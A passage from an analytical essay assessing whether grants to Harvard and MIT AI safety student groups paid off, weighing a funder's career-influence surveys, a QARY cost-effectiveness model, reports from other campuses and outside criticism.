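Most of the careers traced above are those of leaders, who were among the most committed members and are the easiest to find. These careers provide little evidence about the people who enrolled in the autumn 2022 course or later ones.

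Levin has argued that such information matters more than publications. Writing in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum as tlevin, Levin defended Horizon, a fellowship that places technology experts in the US government, against criticism of its fellows' public work. Levin thought that talent programs are better judged by where participants go soon afterward and how good they are. By that standard, a list of the 2022 participants and their current jobs would be more useful than either group's paper count.

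## Did the money spent on university groups pay off?

The groups' main funder, Coefficient Giving, thinks the money paid off. Asya Bergal, a member of its capacity building team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that past programs had large and predictable effects on who works in AI safety now. Her main evidence is a survey by her own team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

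### The funder's survey

Bergal starts from what field-builders call the multiplier effect. If someone spends a little time and persuades an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life, the field gains almost a second career. This only works if people's career choices are fairly easy to influence, and Bergal uses the survey as evidence that they are.

In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Eighty-two people, or 25 percent, named a university group. The next most common answers were 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, at 20 percent, and effective altruism conferences,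 at 12 percent. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding.

Bergal also collected nine personal accounts, three of them from former HAIST members. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, joined a HAIST reading group and met Redwood's chief executive at a HAIST and MAIA retreat. Kaufman thought the conversation had probably led to the job and called HAIST itself "probably fairly counterfactual". Gabriel Wu and Max Nadeau gave the Harvard community similar credit. Bergal admits partly cherry-picking the accounts, so they show that the group changed some careers but not how often.

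### What the survey leaves out

The team surveyed people in or near the field, so the 25 percent is the share of those people who credited a group, not the share of group members who went into the field. The 82 people could have come from a few hundred members or many thousands. Bergal adds that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind.

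The survey's timing is a bigger problem for judging the Boston grants, because the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and HAIST and MAIA received nearly all their money later. The survey therefore can't measure what the larger grants achieved. The only other survey round Bergal describes is from 2020.

Many of the "university groups" were probably effective altruism groups. Bergal writes that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than directly. Open Philanthropy counted 66 groups in its analysis of the 2020 survey. Most were effective altruism groups, and a few focused on particular topics such as AI safety. Open Philanthropy sometimes supported both kinds with a single grant, such as the $405,254 it awarded in November 2023 for *Arcadia Impact — University Group Support*.

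The 2020 survey was smaller and more selective. Eli Rose, who ran it, reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it was by invitation only and had at most 217 respondents. The funder or its advisers knew most of them and expected them to do a lot of good. Rose called the results "primarily data about success stories". Respondents listed groups among their top influences more often than any other item the team looked for. But when the team added up how much each item had helped, groups and discussion platforms together received 10 to 20 percent of the credit, while organizations received 60 to 70 percent. Groups may often bring people into the field, with most of the later help coming from elsewhere.

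Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned about half of the credit that went to groups, and Rose suggested that MIT might have room for much more impact. Both points fit the funder's later decision to spend heavily at Harvard and MIT, though Harvard's good result came from older groups with a different focus.

Other organizations now cite the survey to support field-building, but their endorsements add little independent evidence. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, part of a drive funded by Kairos, uses the 2023 result to argue for groups at dozens more universities. 80,000 Hours, itself a Coefficient Giving grantee, also cites it in *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

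### A 2023 estimate in research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, estimated in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) that a student group at a top university would produce 50 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) for $350,000, or about 140 per $1 million.

One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning. The scientist works at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is about making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates

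QARYs = S × A × ∫ L(t) R(t) P(t) D(t) K(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years.

S is the expected value of the participant's job compared with a research scientist's, and A is ability. Inside the integral, L is time spent on research, R the relevance of the topic, P productivity, D the discount for later work and K the chance that the participant is still in AI. The program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it.

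The Center for AI Safety gives a simple example in which $200,000 supports 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the program, they would study something irrelevant to safety and produce none. The program therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

The estimate for the student group changes greatly as the model adds more realistic assumptions:

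| Assumptions added | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 180 | 520 |
| Chance of a research career, and type of job | 170 | 470 |
| Ability and relevance of the research | 980 | 2,800 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and the discount for later work | 50 | 140 |

By the same method, a summer course for undergraduates scored 19 per $1 million and undergraduate research stipends scored 340. Paying a talented scientist for a year scored 170, and paying a PhD student for five years scored 35.

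The last step has a large effect because, in the model, research loses 20 percent of its value for each year of delay. Work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much as work done today. Student groups lose less from this than the other student programs because some members are already PhD students. A group of only undergraduates, as HAIST originally was, would probably score lower.

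Most of the inputs were guesses. The Center for AI Safety drew on its own staff and anonymous practitioners, and said that most assumptions followed "a short moment of thought" and some later adjustment. The student group is a hypothetical blend of real groups "similar to HAIST, MAIA, or SAIA" (Stanford AI Alignment), so the estimate is partly modeled on the Boston groups but is not a measurement of their results. Reasonable disagreement about which research matters could also change a program's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

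One commenter couldn't tell which inputs came from program data and which from the staff's own views. Others wondered how one year of a scientist's work could produce 84 QARYs. The answer was that the model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Another commenter then checked the code and found every ability setting equal to one. If the scientist had average ability, direct funding's score would fall from 170 to about 17, and the student group would look eight times better instead of slightly worse.

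HAIST and MAIA also cost more than the group in the model. If their late-2023 grants of $550,000 and about $612,000 each covered one year, and the extra money produced no more QARYs, the same 50 QARYs would equal roughly 91 and 82 per $1 million. Both figures would still be higher than those for the summer course and the PhD funding, but this is an early estimate with no later results to support it.

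### Results at other campuses

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships and full-time jobs in 2025–26, which it called an outlier year. It accepted about 170 people into its introductory courses that year, so placements equaled about 9 percent of the intake, although some of those placed had probably joined earlier. Fellowships are often further training, so the number of new researchers is smaller.

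Its more intensive training did badly. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a report on the previous year, Yixiong and Parv wrote that eight people had joined new groups for practicing technical research skills, and that most of them planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, about 40 people had taken part and only two were still working with the initiative. The organizers closed the groups after deciding that such a demanding curriculum needs close supervision. The plans students state during a program are evidently a poor guide to what they do afterward, which is a reason for caution about HAIST's survey of career intentions.

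The University of British Columbia group had a similar problem turning interest into careers. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that Lucy and Josh had hoped to get one to three students excited in the first year, but about 50 people took part in programs and events drew 30 or more. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess the group helped cause some of those choices.

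But the introductory course barely changed participants' plans. Average agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" rose from 3.41 among 22 people at the first session to 3.69 among 16 at the last, and the median stayed at 3.5. Josh had started the group partly because of the multiplier effect. He had expected strong arguments to be enough for many students, and he took the result as evidence against that. Participants also showed little interest in research projects. Nobody completed one during the first attempt, and only two people came to the second.

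Lucy and Josh suggested that safety careers seemed out of reach because the university had no faculty in the field, the city had no significant safety organizations and the group had no successful alumni. Harvard and MIT students have all three nearby, so the Boston groups may do better for reasons that have little to do with their grants. For the same reason, their results may not carry over to other campuses.

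### Would the students have entered the field anyway?

Almost nobody has tested whether the money paid off. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist examined 17 programs, including Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship and MATS. None had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part, even though the programs reject most applicants and keep the applicants' scores.

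According to Thomas-Walters, a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Participants can guess at the first condition, but only employers know much about the second. Among MATS alumni, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have found another way into the field.

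Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into safety work faster. In an alumni survey, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS but had not published them. The funder may therefore have better evidence than its surveys, but outsiders can't check it.

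Getting people into the field sooner has some value, but much less than adding a whole career. In one of Bergal's accounts, a former Oxford student guessed that they took AI safety seriously about six months sooner because of friends at the university. Georgia Tech's organizers noticed that nearly all the members who went on to competitive fellowships had been interested from early on. Groups like this may mostly find committed students and help them along. If so, the number of placements overstates the groups' effect.

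### Other objections

HAIST's founders acknowledged that some members might go on to make AI more powerful, and critics raised the same worry in comments on Bergal's post. One commenter answered with figures from a MATS alumni survey, in which 49 percent worked on alignment or control and 1.4 percent on capabilities. Another, writing as part of MATS, gave a less favorable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Both argued that each extra researcher matters far more in safety because the field is so much smaller.

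MATS, however, selects people who already want to do safety research. An introductory course advertised in computer science classes probably sends a larger share of its students into ordinary AI jobs than MATS does. The figures also depend on how one counts safety work at companies that build advanced AI, where several HAIST alumni now work. One commenter thought field-building does harm when it mostly leads people to places that reward them for building more powerful systems.

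A broader version of the objection is that earlier efforts to draw attention to AI risk helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One reply was that anyone who blames field-building for these companies should also credit it for the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risks. Another was that AI now attracts so much money that student programs can hardly speed it up. The second reply applies better to the grants to HAIST and MAIA, because nearly all of them came after the release of ChatGPT.

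Organizers may also benefit more than ordinary members. In the 2020 survey, a fair number of those who credited a group had founded or run it, and some said this role was important to the group's effect on them. Most of the HAIST members whose careers are easy to trace were organizers too. If the benefit comes mainly from running a group, a cheap group might achieve nearly as much as an expensive one. But groups find their organizers through courses. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20 percent of people who took the course became engaged members, but more than 90 percent of organizers and engaged members had taken it.

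Some people think students who start now have too little time to contribute. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of those who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. Bergal answered that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's report, thought a beginner would usually need three years or more to reach an organization doing good research. Both could be right, since the funder mostly hears about the people who progress fastest. The objection matters more for new grants than for the early ones, because a student who started college in autumn 2022 could have graduated by the spring of 2026.

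### Criticism from outside the field

The Washington Post covered campus AI safety groups in a July 2023 article that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The article focused on Stanford but listed Harvard and MIT among about 20 campuses with such groups. It reported that Open Philanthropy's fellowship could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year and cover up to $100,000 in group expenses.

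Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the newspaper that the conversation had been "hijacked". Gebru and other critics argued that the movement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that those harms deserve a strong response but have the same root cause, AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. Levine added that others had been giving the more speculative risks too little attention.

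This dispute is about what the money should achieve, so more placements wouldn't settle it. Someone who shares Gebru's view might see it as a loss when a student moves from studying biased algorithms to studying AI takeover. The students' research doesn't always fit that division, though. The AISST member's paper on chatbots that treat users differently according to their apparent wealth deals with a harm that already exists.

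Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped teach a course on human extinction, complained that much of the movement's writing appeared on its own online forums and so avoided review by outside experts. This applies less to the Boston groups, because their members have published at academic conferences and worked with professors. But most of the public evidence on whether the groups are effective appeared on those forums.

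### An illustration: cost per changed career

The table divides the about $2.88 million that Open Philanthropy earmarked for the two student groups by three invented numbers of changed careers. It also gives the cost per year of safety work gained if the groups only brought each person into the field six months sooner, and if they led each person to do five years of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

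| Careers changed | Cost per career | Cost per year gained, if six months sooner | Cost per year gained, if five extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $288,000 | $576,000 | $58,000 |
| 30 | $96,000 | $192,000 | $19,000 |
| 100 | $29,000 | $58,000 | $5,800 |

For comparison, the Center for AI Safety assumed that a year of research costs $500,000 for a talented scientist and $50,000 for a PhD student. If the grants changed 10 careers by six months each, they would look like a bad deal, because each year gained would cost more than a year of an experienced scientist's research and produce mostly beginners' work. If they changed 100 careers by five years each, they would be a bargain, even after adding the salaries that employers pay. The table leaves out volunteers' time and treats all the money as spent.

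The highest number, 100 changed careers, is hard to reach. 80,000 Hours illustrates the value of another program by assuming that it made each graduate now in the field about 10 percent more likely to join. If HAIST and MAIA had the same effect, 100 changed careers would require about 1,000 alumni working in AI safety, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field had just over a thousand people in 2025. If the groups were decisive for half of their alumni in the field, 200 alumni would be enough. At that rate, ten changed careers would require only 20, and Kaufman, Wu and Nadeau have already said that the Harvard community made a real difference to their careers.
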